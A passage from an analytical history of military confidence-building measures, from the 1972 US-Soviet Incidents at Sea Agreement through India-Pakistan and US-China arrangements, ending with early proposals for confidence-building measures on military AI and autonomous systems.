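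The Soviet side also wanted to discuss encounters between aircraft, which Warner's instructions did not cover. The two delegations nevertheless signed a provisional understanding. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a memorandum to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1971) reported that Moscow would make its final approval depend on a second round that took up its concerns about aircraft. He favoured going ahead, but wanted a study to make sure that the American position "would adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests". Nixon ordered the study a week later, in the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 140* (1971), with a formal agreement as the aim.

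These papers support an argument by Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he said that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension between them.

He explains the terms well, but not why the two sides reached an agreement. The Soviet government gave way on fixed distances, with only a promise that the parties could return to the question. In exchange it got rules on encounters between aircraft. It seems to have wanted an agreement more than any particular clause.

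By then the two sides also had a deadline, Nixon's visit to Moscow in May 1972. It was announced in the same week as the first round of talks, as Richard Moss points out in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, immediately concluded that the talks would succeed because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits", as Winkler quotes him in a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, just before Nixon left for Moscow, where Warner, by then secretary of the navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May. It came into force the same day, according to the official catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972).

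Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, gives a different reason for the speed. He argues that the delegations needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs held a practical discussion away from political attention. Both explanations can be true. Naval officers could settle the details quickly because they knew the problem at first hand, and the summit gave their governments a reason to approve the result by a certain date.

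### How the agreement works

The agreement sets these rules for captains and pilots:

- Ships must keep clear of each other to avoid collision, and must not hinder the other side's formations or get in the way of ships that are launching aircraft or refuelling.
- A ship that is watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger or embarrass it.
- Crews must not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges.
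- Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with great caution. They must not practise attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects nearby.
- Ships in sight of one another must use agreed signals, and must warn others when submarines are exercising near them.

None of these rules contains a number, so captains have to judge how far away is far enough. The Americans wanted to leave them this discretion, which the Soviet delegation had tried to avoid. The agreement makes up for the vagueness with procedures. The two navies give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. In the first year they also drew up special signals so that captains could tell each other what they were about to do.

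After an incident, the offended navy contacts the other through its naval attaché, the officer who represents it at its country's embassy. The two navies then discuss the case at an annual meeting, which the two countries take turns hosting. The first meeting was due to open in Washington on 14 May 1973, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). That month the two governments extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant and other non-military ships.

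The meetings worked partly because they were private. The US Navy had a stamp restricting the relevant papers to American and Soviet readers. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. Before 1972 each side had usually made its accusations in the newspapers, where such an admission would have been very damaging.

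A dispute in 1980 shows how the annual review held up when relations were bad. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. In April, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeated violations against the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. American officials considered postponing the May review in Moscow.

Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a legal adviser named Cifrino talked the Americans out of postponing the review. He argued that Moscow could treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went but declined the more lavish entertainment. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

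### Whether it reduced incidents

American officials were pleased with the agreement. In 1983 John Lehman, a hawkish secretary of the navy, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were well below the level of the 1960s and early 1970s.

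How far the number of incidents fell is less clear. Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. But according to Bogart's review of *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler lists only some 250 hostile encounters from 1945 to 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since then. Winkler's book runs to 2016, so his counts average about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it.

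These figures can't all measure the same thing. At 100 incidents a year, a navy would pass Winkler's 27-year total within about two and a half years. His later count also includes encounters with the Chinese navy, and the agreement gave both sides a reason to record minor violations that they might once have ignored. McKinney reads Winkler's evidence as showing a dramatic fall in the number and severity of incidents. A fall is likely, but its size depends on which encounters one counts.

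The war of October 1973 between Israel and its Arab neighbours is perhaps better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Their captains were under much more strain than the captain of the Walker had been in 1967, yet no serious incident occurred between the two navies. Pedrozo gives part of the credit to the agreement, which was then less than 18 months old.

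The agreement applies only on and over the high seas. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed off Crimea. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter* reports that each government blamed the other, much as in 1967.

Governments have nonetheless kept the agreement and copied it. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement with Moscow. American and Russian officers met for the annual review as recently as 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

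### Palomares, Thule and the agreement of 1971

The Accidents Measures Agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, dealt with the graver danger of accidents involving nuclear weapons. Two American accidents had shown this danger. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven airmen died, and the conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, and the conventional explosives again went off and spread radioactive material. The United States then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert.

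Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. But Thule had one of the radars meant to warn Washington of a missile attack, so an explosion there could have looked like the start of a war.

In the 1971 agreement, each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each would tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. It would do the same if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each would also give notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its territory towards the other. On the same day, they agreed to add satellite links to the hotline.

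The clauses on unexplained detonations and warning systems closely match the danger at Thule. This match is the main argument that the accidents were a cause, but the argument isn't strong. The ideas were older than the accidents. The CIA had considered in 1961 how a leader might explain a stray weapon, and the American working paper of December 1962 had proposed notice of unusually large numbers of missile launches. More than three and a half years also passed between Thule and the signature.

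The agreement came more directly from the strategic arms talks, where negotiators worked out the text. The two governments signed it without waiting for the limits on missiles, which took until May 1972. As with the hotline in 1963, they were able to agree on the easier issue once they had separated it from the harder ones. The accidents may have made the subject seem more pressing to the negotiators, but the talks gave them a place to deal with it.

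Washington and Moscow later placed the 1971 agreement under the joint Standing Consultative Commission, which also oversaw their new limits on missiles and missile defences. The commission's founding memorandum, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists all three agreements. The two navies kept charge of the naval agreement, which is one reason its reviews could continue when relations between the governments worsened.

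### Agreement without a single crisis

The Walker collisions are the best candidate for a crisis that led to the naval agreement. They were sudden and widely noticed, and they involved exactly the danger that the agreement addresses. But they hurt nobody, and the agreement was not signed until five years later. They probably helped bring about the American proposal, which followed within a year, but they had no visible effect on the Soviet decision, which the agreement also required.

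The Cuban missile crisis is connected to the incidents at sea, but in a way that does not easily support the strong form of the crisis claim. Moss, following Winkler, traces the incidents partly to the Soviet naval build-up after 1962. If so, the missile crisis helped to create the problem at sea, and the solution came ten years later for other reasons. Without Cuba, the strong form holds only if two decades of collisions, near-misses and mock attacks count as one crisis.

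The evidence also counts against the weak form of the claim, that alarming events reliably speed adoption. The encounters of the 1950s were much deadlier than those of the 1960s and produced no common rules. The bomber crash of May 1968 killed a Soviet crew while an American offer of talks was pending, and Moscow still didn't answer. If the claim were right, that offer should have succeeded in 1968.

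Without the incidents, the two navies would have had little to negotiate about. Officers on both sides learned from them in detail what had to stop, so the rules were easy to write once the governments wanted them. The governments came to want rules as the Soviet navy grew and relations improved, and an approaching summit then led them to sign the text sooner.

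## Later measures with and without a crisis, 1975 to 2023

Rival governments adopted many more confidence-building measures after the early 1970s. Five of them are especially useful for testing the crisis claim, because what preceded them ranges from a lethal disaster to no particular event. The five are not a random sample, but a single clear case of a measure adopted without a crisis would refute the strong form of the claim.

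### The war scare of 1983 and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. President Ronald Reagan called the link between them the first new direct channel between Washington and Moscow since the hotline of 1963 (Reagan Library, 1987). The dates only weakly support the idea that the centres, like the hotline, were a response to a scare, although many writers count the autumn of 1983 as the most dangerous period between the two countries since the Cuban missile crisis.

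A working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner recommended such centres in an interim report in 1983, several months before that autumn's scare. Warner, a former navy secretary, had led the American side in the talks on incidents at sea. As Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the plan, staff would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The two sides would also explain actions that the other might misread, stay in touch if terrorists got hold of a nuclear weapon, and discuss their nuclear doctrines. Reagan had offered Moscow some confidence-building measures of his own in November 1982.

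The scare included two events in September 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people that had strayed into Soviet airspace. On 26 September Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch at an early-warning centre, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would be much larger, and treated the warning as false.

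In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, one of a series of annual exercises in which headquarters staff rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons. This time they used new procedures and message formats, and pretended to move their forces from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying dummy warheads.

The Soviet military reacted unusually strongly. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions, grounded its other flights from 4 to 10 November, and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this and decided not to raise the American alert level.

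These details come from a secret report that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, completed in 1990. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published it in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after a 12-year effort to have it declassified. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" without meaning to, and that the Soviet fear was genuine.

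The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He went through archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries and found no sign that their leaders expected an attack. A Czechoslovak intelligence report gave Able Archer barely a page. The Soviet Politburo met on 15 November, just after the exercise, and discussed only domestic business. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, later said the matter had never reached it. Miles also found that RYaN, the Soviet programme meant to detect a surprise attack, was still a research project, and its designers were arguing over which signs to count.

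The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. The board's best evidence concerns air force units in East Germany and Poland, while Miles's concerns the Soviet leadership. Perroots wrote in January 1989 that one Soviet air army's alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The National Security Archive (2025) republished his document after the State Department had deleted it from an official history. Commanders in the field could have made such preparations without the Politburo hearing of it. Some Politburo records are still secret, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was in hospital, so the archives don't settle the question. On the present evidence, though, it seems unlikely that Soviet leaders panicked over Able Archer.

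The crisis claim depends more on what leaders knew about the danger than on how great it was. If Miles is right, fear caused by Able Archer can't be why Soviet leaders agreed to the centres. American leaders learned of the danger late and in pieces. No daily intelligence brief to Reagan mentioned the Soviet reaction during the exercise. A 1984 intelligence estimate found that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. That June the CIA director sent Reagan a more worrying list of indicators, and Reagan called the events "really scary". The board's full assessment reached the White House more than two years after the two governments signed the agreement on the centres. Petrov's false alarm became public only in the 1990s.

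Reagan already wanted better contact before he read the CIA's list. A week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviet leaders were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them, and that he and his secretary of state had talked about setting up channels. His former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered him as much more dismissive of Soviet fears. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, but the entry refers to Soviet anxiety in general and doesn't mention Able Archer.

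The general tension had some effect. Gottemoeller and Zhukov credit the events of 1983 with adding momentum to a Senate resolution of 1984, in which Nunn and Warner urged Reagan to negotiate on the centres. They also suggest that the year influenced Anatoly Chernyaev, a Soviet official who later became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. After the destruction of the Korean airliner, the one event of that autumn that everybody knew about, he wrote in his diary that the world could perish through the "nervous breakdown" of one leader. Miles quotes Chernyaev as ruling out any real fear of a nuclear attack, but he could easily have worried about an unstable leader without expecting an imminent attack.

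Even so, the negotiations had to wait for better relations. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to expert talks on the centres at their Geneva summit in November 1985. According to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the experts met twice in 1986, and formal negotiations took only two short rounds in 1987. Warner told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the idea began to come to fruition "only when it became clear" that the two sides would drop their hard rhetoric and negotiate. He had an interest in praising his own proposal, but not in crediting its success to better relations, so his remark is some evidence that they mattered.

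The centres were also a poor fit for the danger of 1983. They began work in April 1988 as two offices that faxed each other notices over satellite links, at first mainly about missile launches. The State Department notes that the two governments did not intend them to manage crises. According to CIA reports cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, American negotiators suggested that the centres also handle notices of military exercises, but Soviet negotiators insisted on nuclear matters only. That would be odd if an exercise had recently terrified the Soviet government. The Soviet position may have a simpler explanation, though, since diplomats were already discussing exercises at a conference in Stockholm.

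The centres have worked well as a channel for routine messages. The American centre handled about 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. In 2022, despite the war in Ukraine, it sent 1,182 notifications under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. After Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the Americans kept sending notices voluntarily until June.

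The centres have also helped in an emergency. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its military alert while the Pentagon's link to Moscow was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell the Russian government that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with a failure in January 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian centre would have prevented the alert, which is plausible because that centre is inside the defence ministry. They concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a war.

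The 1983 case therefore only modestly supports the weak form of the crisis claim. Public alarm helped the senators keep an existing proposal under consideration, but it made no progress for two years after the scare and then succeeded as relations improved.

### Chernobyl and the convention on early notification

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 had a much faster effect. Five months later, on 26 September, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency aid. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once. The notification convention came into force a month later.

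Chernobyl was a civil accident, and the convention exists to protect people from radiation, not to prevent war, so it is not strictly a confidence-building measure. But it requires governments to tell each other promptly about embarrassing failures at home, much as confidence-building measures do.

Soviet authorities took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident, while the fallout spread across Europe. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a government to report an accident's time, place and nature, and any other information needed to assess it. The government must notify the agency and, directly or through the agency, the countries that the accident may affect.

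Negotiators could finish the convention in four months because most of its content already existed. In 1984 the agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped to write, and these became the basis of the convention.

They also allow an unusually clear comparison of governments' positions before and after the accident. For two years governments had a text but did not want to make it binding, and within months of the accident they changed their minds. Nothing else that happened in 1986 explains the change as well. This makes Chernobyl, together with the 1963 hotline, the best evidence for the weak form of the claim.

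Chernobyl differed from the scare of 1983 in several ways. It had killed 31 plant workers and firemen by the time of the signing, and West European governments estimated their economic losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly in contaminated food. No government could doubt that the accident had happened. Governments also had a commercial reason to act, because the nuclear industry needed the public's trust, whereas no industry depends in this way on a hotline between two militaries. About 390 nuclear power plants were in operation, and delegates in Vienna stressed that the agreements would help to restore public confidence in nuclear energy.

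Even after a shock of this size, governments accepted little more than they were comfortable with. They have to report an accident only if radioactive material seems likely to cross a border and to matter for safety in another country, and they can insist that the information stay confidential. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference passed the idea on for later discussion.

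It also excluded accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers promised to disclose any likely to affect a neighbour. Hans Blix, the head of the agency, called the result the "common denominator" achievable that day.

It is uncertain whether the convention would have helped in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, blamed the delay on a failure to grasp how large the accident was and that the contamination would cross the border. If so, a binding duty to report might have made no difference, because the government didn't yet understand what it had to report. Asked a similar question, Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". He was right in law, but a government can still hide an accident for a while.

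The convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Accidents serious enough to test it have been rare. In autumn 2017 a cloud of radioactive ruthenium drifted over much of Europe, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russian authorities denied any accident there, and no government ever reported one. The levels over Europe were harmless, so the duty to notify may not have applied. But the episode shows how much the convention depends on a government's willingness to admit an accident.

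### Helsinki and Stockholm

Military exercises had worried European governments long before Able Archer, because an army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering to attack. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 therefore called for governments to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Inviting observers was voluntary.

No crisis produced these measures. The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since the 1950s, mainly to get Western recognition of the borders drawn after the Second World War. Western governments agreed to one once relations had improved in the early 1970s, and in return asked for concessions on human rights and military openness. The notices were a small part of this bargain.

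The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 gives the strong form only limited support. Soviet and allied armies invaded after a summer of exercises in and around the country, so the danger does match a measure requiring advance notice of exercises. But the invasion came seven years before the Final Act, and it was a deliberate attack, which a promise of notice would hardly have prevented. It also set back the conference, because Western governments didn't want to reward Moscow by attending. Governments may have learned from the invasion what to ask for in the text, but it didn't bring the agreement closer.

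Notices of military exercises under the Helsinki Final Act were voluntary, so states could leave out details. In September 1981, during the confrontation between the Polish government and the Solidarity trade union, Soviet forces held a very large exercise called Zapad-81 near Poland. Moscow announced the exercise but left out the number of troops.

In 1978 France proposed a conference on stronger measures. Governments agreed on its mandate at a meeting in Madrid in September 1983, and the conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. By then the Soviet Union had walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles, so Stockholm was one of the few places where the two blocs were still discussing security.

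The negotiators in Madrid had settled the conference's mandate before the worst of that autumn's tensions, so the war scare did not lead to the conference, though the timing might suggest it did. The destruction of the Korean airliner came just before the Madrid meeting closed and nearly spoiled it. The scare may have made governments more anxious to keep talking, but the talks then produced little for more than two years.

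The 35 governments concluded the Stockholm Document in September 1986. They agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and to invite observers to the larger ones. They also accepted inspections that the host could not refuse, which the Soviet Union had resisted for decades. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, had come to Stockholm in August to announce that his government would accept them.

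The change of Soviet leader explains this better than the Chernobyl accident does. The accident happened four months earlier and may have strengthened Gorbachev's case against secrecy. But in January 1986, three months before the accident, he had already removed one of the main obstacles by agreeing to leave naval exercises for a later stage.

The inspections worked. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and similar visits became routine on both sides. Governments strengthened the rules in the Vienna Document of 1990 and its later versions. The American centre still received 1,561 notices under the document in 2022, according to figures in Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

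The rules were much less useful against a government that had decided on war. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of the Russian troops massing on its border. Russia gave none and invaded two weeks later.

Helsinki and Stockholm are the best evidence against the strong form of the crisis claim. Governments in two hostile alliances adopted confidence-building measures twice, and Stockholm's were more intrusive than the hotline or the naval rules. Each agreement followed some earlier alarm, but none was close enough in both time and subject to count as the cause. The process was slow, however, taking eight years from the French proposal to the Stockholm Document, while the governments in Vienna acted within months of Chernobyl.

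### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan had two crises and signed three agreements within about five years, but the timing alone doesn't show that each agreement came from a crisis. In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held Brasstacks, an exercise of well over 100,000 troops in the desert near the Pakistani border. Pakistani commanders feared it might turn into an invasion and moved their own forces forward. India then reinforced its side, and by late January 1987 both governments were worried enough to open talks. In early February they agreed to start pulling troops back.

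The first agreement came on 31 December 1988, when the prime ministers, Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, signed a pledge not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of the sites every January. Brasstacks is a poor explanation for this agreement. Gandhi and Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, had already made the same pledge orally in December 1985, a year before the exercise began, and the written agreement does not cover exercises. Bhutto had taken office less than a month before the signing, which suggests that the arrival of a new civilian government mattered more than a crisis almost two years old.

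The second crisis came in the spring of 1990. An uprising had broken out in Indian-held Kashmir, India accused Pakistan of arming the rebels, and both armies strengthened their positions. The US government was alarmed enough to send Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to both capitals in May. It is disputed whether the two countries came near nuclear war, and several American diplomats who served there at the time have denied that they did. Soon after Gates's visit, India offered Pakistan a set of confidence-building measures.

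On 6 April 1991 India and Pakistan signed an agreement to give each other notice of major exercises and another to keep combat aircraft away from the border. Under the first agreement, larger exercises need longer notice, and neither side may point the main force in a major exercise at the other, as Pakistani commanders had feared India was doing in Brasstacks. These terms came from the Brasstacks crisis, although the timing of the agreement suggests that the second crisis may have prompted it.

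This supports the weak form of the claim, with the qualification that one crisis may show governments what is missing without making them act. Brasstacks showed both armies exactly which rule they lacked, but they agreed to it only four years later, after a second crisis and some American pressure.

A similar delay followed the next big confrontation. In 2002 India and Pakistan had hundreds of thousands of troops facing each other after an attack on India's parliament, and Chatham House notes serious concern at the time that a miscommunication could lead to nuclear war. The United States helped to calm the situation. In 2004, after relations had begun to improve, they agreed in two days of talks to set up a permanent hotline to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war.

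These measures have a mixed record. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, through the Kargil war of 1999 and every later crisis. The notices of exercises have also been fairly reliable. But Chatham House questions how effective the 2004 hotline is while trust remains so low.

An accident in March 2022 supports this doubt. An Indian cruise missile without a nuclear warhead flew into Pakistan after what India called a technical malfunction. It killed no one. India didn't publicly acknowledge the launch for two days, and Pakistani officials complained that it hadn't warned them immediately. The CIA's analysts had thought in 1961 that a direct line would help most in the case of a stray missile.

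### The United States and China

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. Two earlier confrontations had given officers reason to want such an agreement. In October 1994 an American carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea for days, and Chinese fighters flew out in response. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups towards Taiwan after Chinese missile tests. The agreement set up regular meetings on safety at sea but contained no rules for ships or pilots. Mark Valencia, in Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?*, dismisses it as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking".

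On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where Chinese authorities held its 24 crew members for 11 days while the two governments argued over an apology.

The collision of 2001 is among the clearest cases of a serious crisis that failed to produce a measure, and it suggests that alarming events do not reliably speed up agreement. The collision killed someone, occupied both presidents, and was exactly the kind of accident that rules of conduct address. The two governments had a tested model in the Incidents at Sea Agreement and a place to negotiate in the meetings set up in 1998. Yet they agreed on no new rules of conduct for more than 13 years.

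The main obstacle was a disagreement about whether the American plane should have been there. China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States regards it as lawful. Rules that made close surveillance safer would have helped the United States, which was doing the surveillance. This had been less of a problem in 1972, because the Soviet navy by then operated worldwide and its ships needed protection as much as American ones did. In 2001 China's navy mostly stayed near home. If this explanation is right, China's interest in such rules should grow as its fleet does.

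American officials also had doubts. Pedrozo, who worked on the negotiations for the 1998 agreement and later advised on investigations under it, argues against an incidents-at-sea agreement with China, though he accepts that one could in theory reduce the risk of miscalculation. Valencia adds that signing one would strengthen the impression of a new Cold War.

In April 2014 the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. In November the two countries agreed on two memoranda, one on giving notice of major military activities and one on how ships should behave when they meet. They added rules for aircraft in 2015.

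President Xi Jinping proposed both memoranda to President Obama in June 2013, before two fresh incidents. A Chinese ship cut across the bow of the American cruiser Cowpens in December 2013, and a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane in August 2014. At most, these incidents sped up work that was already under way.

The results have been disappointing. Valencia notes that the Soviet agreement said what captains "shall" do, while the 2014 and 2015 texts are voluntary and use "should" and "may". The memorandum leaves pilots to decide what counts as a safe distance, so an approach that the American pilot reports as reckless can seem professional to the Chinese one. In autumn 2018 a Chinese destroyer nearly hit the American destroyer Decatur. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of its aircraft in two years,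 more than in the previous decade.

Valencia argues that these encounters are deliberate. Chinese commanders send ships and planes to show that the Americans are unwelcome, and a code against accidents does little to stop deliberate behaviour. This is persuasive but incomplete, because Soviet captains had also harassed American ships on purpose, and the 1972 agreement seems to have restrained them. The Soviet government wanted its captains to stop, at least by 1972, while the Chinese government apparently sees some benefit in the pressure.

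### Calls that nobody answers

After the 2001 collision the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials who would talk to him, though he was a retired admiral and knew some of them personally. The two governments had agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and added one between their defence ministries in 2008, but neither solved the problem. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that the few American calls had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. His ministry said that the Americans had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation.

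This is partly because a Chinese officer who answers the phone needs instructions from party leaders before he can say anything useful, and in the first hours the leaders may still be finding out what happened. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a government unused to routine communication without constant supervision from above.

But Chinese officials also have a principled objection. In an August 2023 paper on nuclear risks, their government argued that preventing crises should come before controlling them, and criticised countries that create crises while calling for risk reduction. On this view, a reliable hotline makes it safer for American forces to operate close to China, and leaving a call unanswered keeps some of the risk with the Americans. Not answering can also be a form of protest.

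Chatham House argues that a channel works in a crisis only if both sides have an interest in resolving it. This is true, but the design of the channel matters more than this suggests. Gottemoeller and Zhukov list three requirements: somebody has to receive the message, pass it to the right agencies and do so quickly. Staff at the American and Russian centres receive messages routinely, because they test the line with each other every two hours and exchange notices that treaties require. They don't have to decide whether to answer, as a minister does when he gets a phone call during a dispute and can refuse it without breaking any agreement.

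Governments can cancel even routine meetings. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing called off several military exchanges, including the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. The balloon incident six months later did not lead Beijing to resume them. High-level military talks resumed in December 2023, a month after Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to restart them.

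## AI proposals and government action before the 2026 incidents

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they also agreed that their governments would discuss AI. By then, American researchers had been drafting confidence-building measures for AI for almost three years, many of them taken from the Cold War agreements.

### What the proposals copied

The proposal that most directly copies the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is the "international autonomous incidents agreement", which Horowitz and Scharre put forward in CNAS's January 2021 report. It deals with drones or robot ships that do something unexpected in a disputed area, such as crossing a border or opening fire. A human officer can understand an order like "defend our claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programming even when the situation has changed, and the other side can't tell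 whether anybody intended the result. Under the agreement, militaries would follow common rules for how these systems behave, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and consult after incidents, possibly over a hotline.

Rules of conduct suit autonomous systems because anyone nearby can see whether a machine follows them. A limit on the machine's autonomy would be hard to verify, because foreign inspectors can't see how it is programmed.

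Horowitz and Scharre also borrowed from prize law, the old European rules for ships in wartime. Captains at sea were out of touch with their governments, so the rules settled in advance which ships they could attack and how they had to protect the crews. For a drone that has lost its radio link, this is arguably a closer parallel than the 1972 agreement. But it is a discouraging precedent, because the rules collapsed in the First World War, when submarines couldn't follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack.

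CNAS is less accurate about the history of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It treats the agreement as part of the strategic arms talks and says that the two sides had been negotiating since 1967, which omits the years when Moscow ignored the American offer. The mistake matters because CNAS bases its case on all countries' shared interest in avoiding an accidental war, and doesn't treat a crisis as a condition for agreement. Washington and Moscow already shared that interest in 1968, but it wasn't enough to produce an agreement.

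Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had also cited the 1972 agreement when he called for US–China measures on military AI in February 2020. But few people had worked out any details. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study the proposal. The charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* relays a remark from the workshop that followed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

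CNAS then published *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart 2024), a longer report on uncrewed ships and aircraft by Tom Shugart, a former submarine officer. On 14 March 2023 a Russian fighter had dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flown in front of it and struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart argues that this would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The collision exposed this gap in the agreement, but more than a year later he was still asking for rules to fill it.

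Shugart proposed going ahead without a reluctant rival. After a wargame that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones even if China refused them or broke them, according to Breaking Defense. This approach doesn't require China's agreement, so it doesn't need a crisis to persuade China.

The workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held in 2023 dealt with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In the proceedings, Shoker and colleagues took the idea of a crisis hotline from the Cold War, and the idea of sharing incident reports from aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, where companies and agencies already report near-misses to each other. They worried about a confrontation in which neither government knows whether a person or a machine made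 a decision, or whether a video of a leader is genuine.

They had few examples involving foundation models, and admitted that the risks were still largely unconfirmed. To illustrate the danger of trusting machines too much, they used a case from 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had at first identified the plane as military. The commander of another American ship nearby had correctly judged that it was civilian, but he assumed the Aegis system was more reliable than his own judgment and kept quiet.

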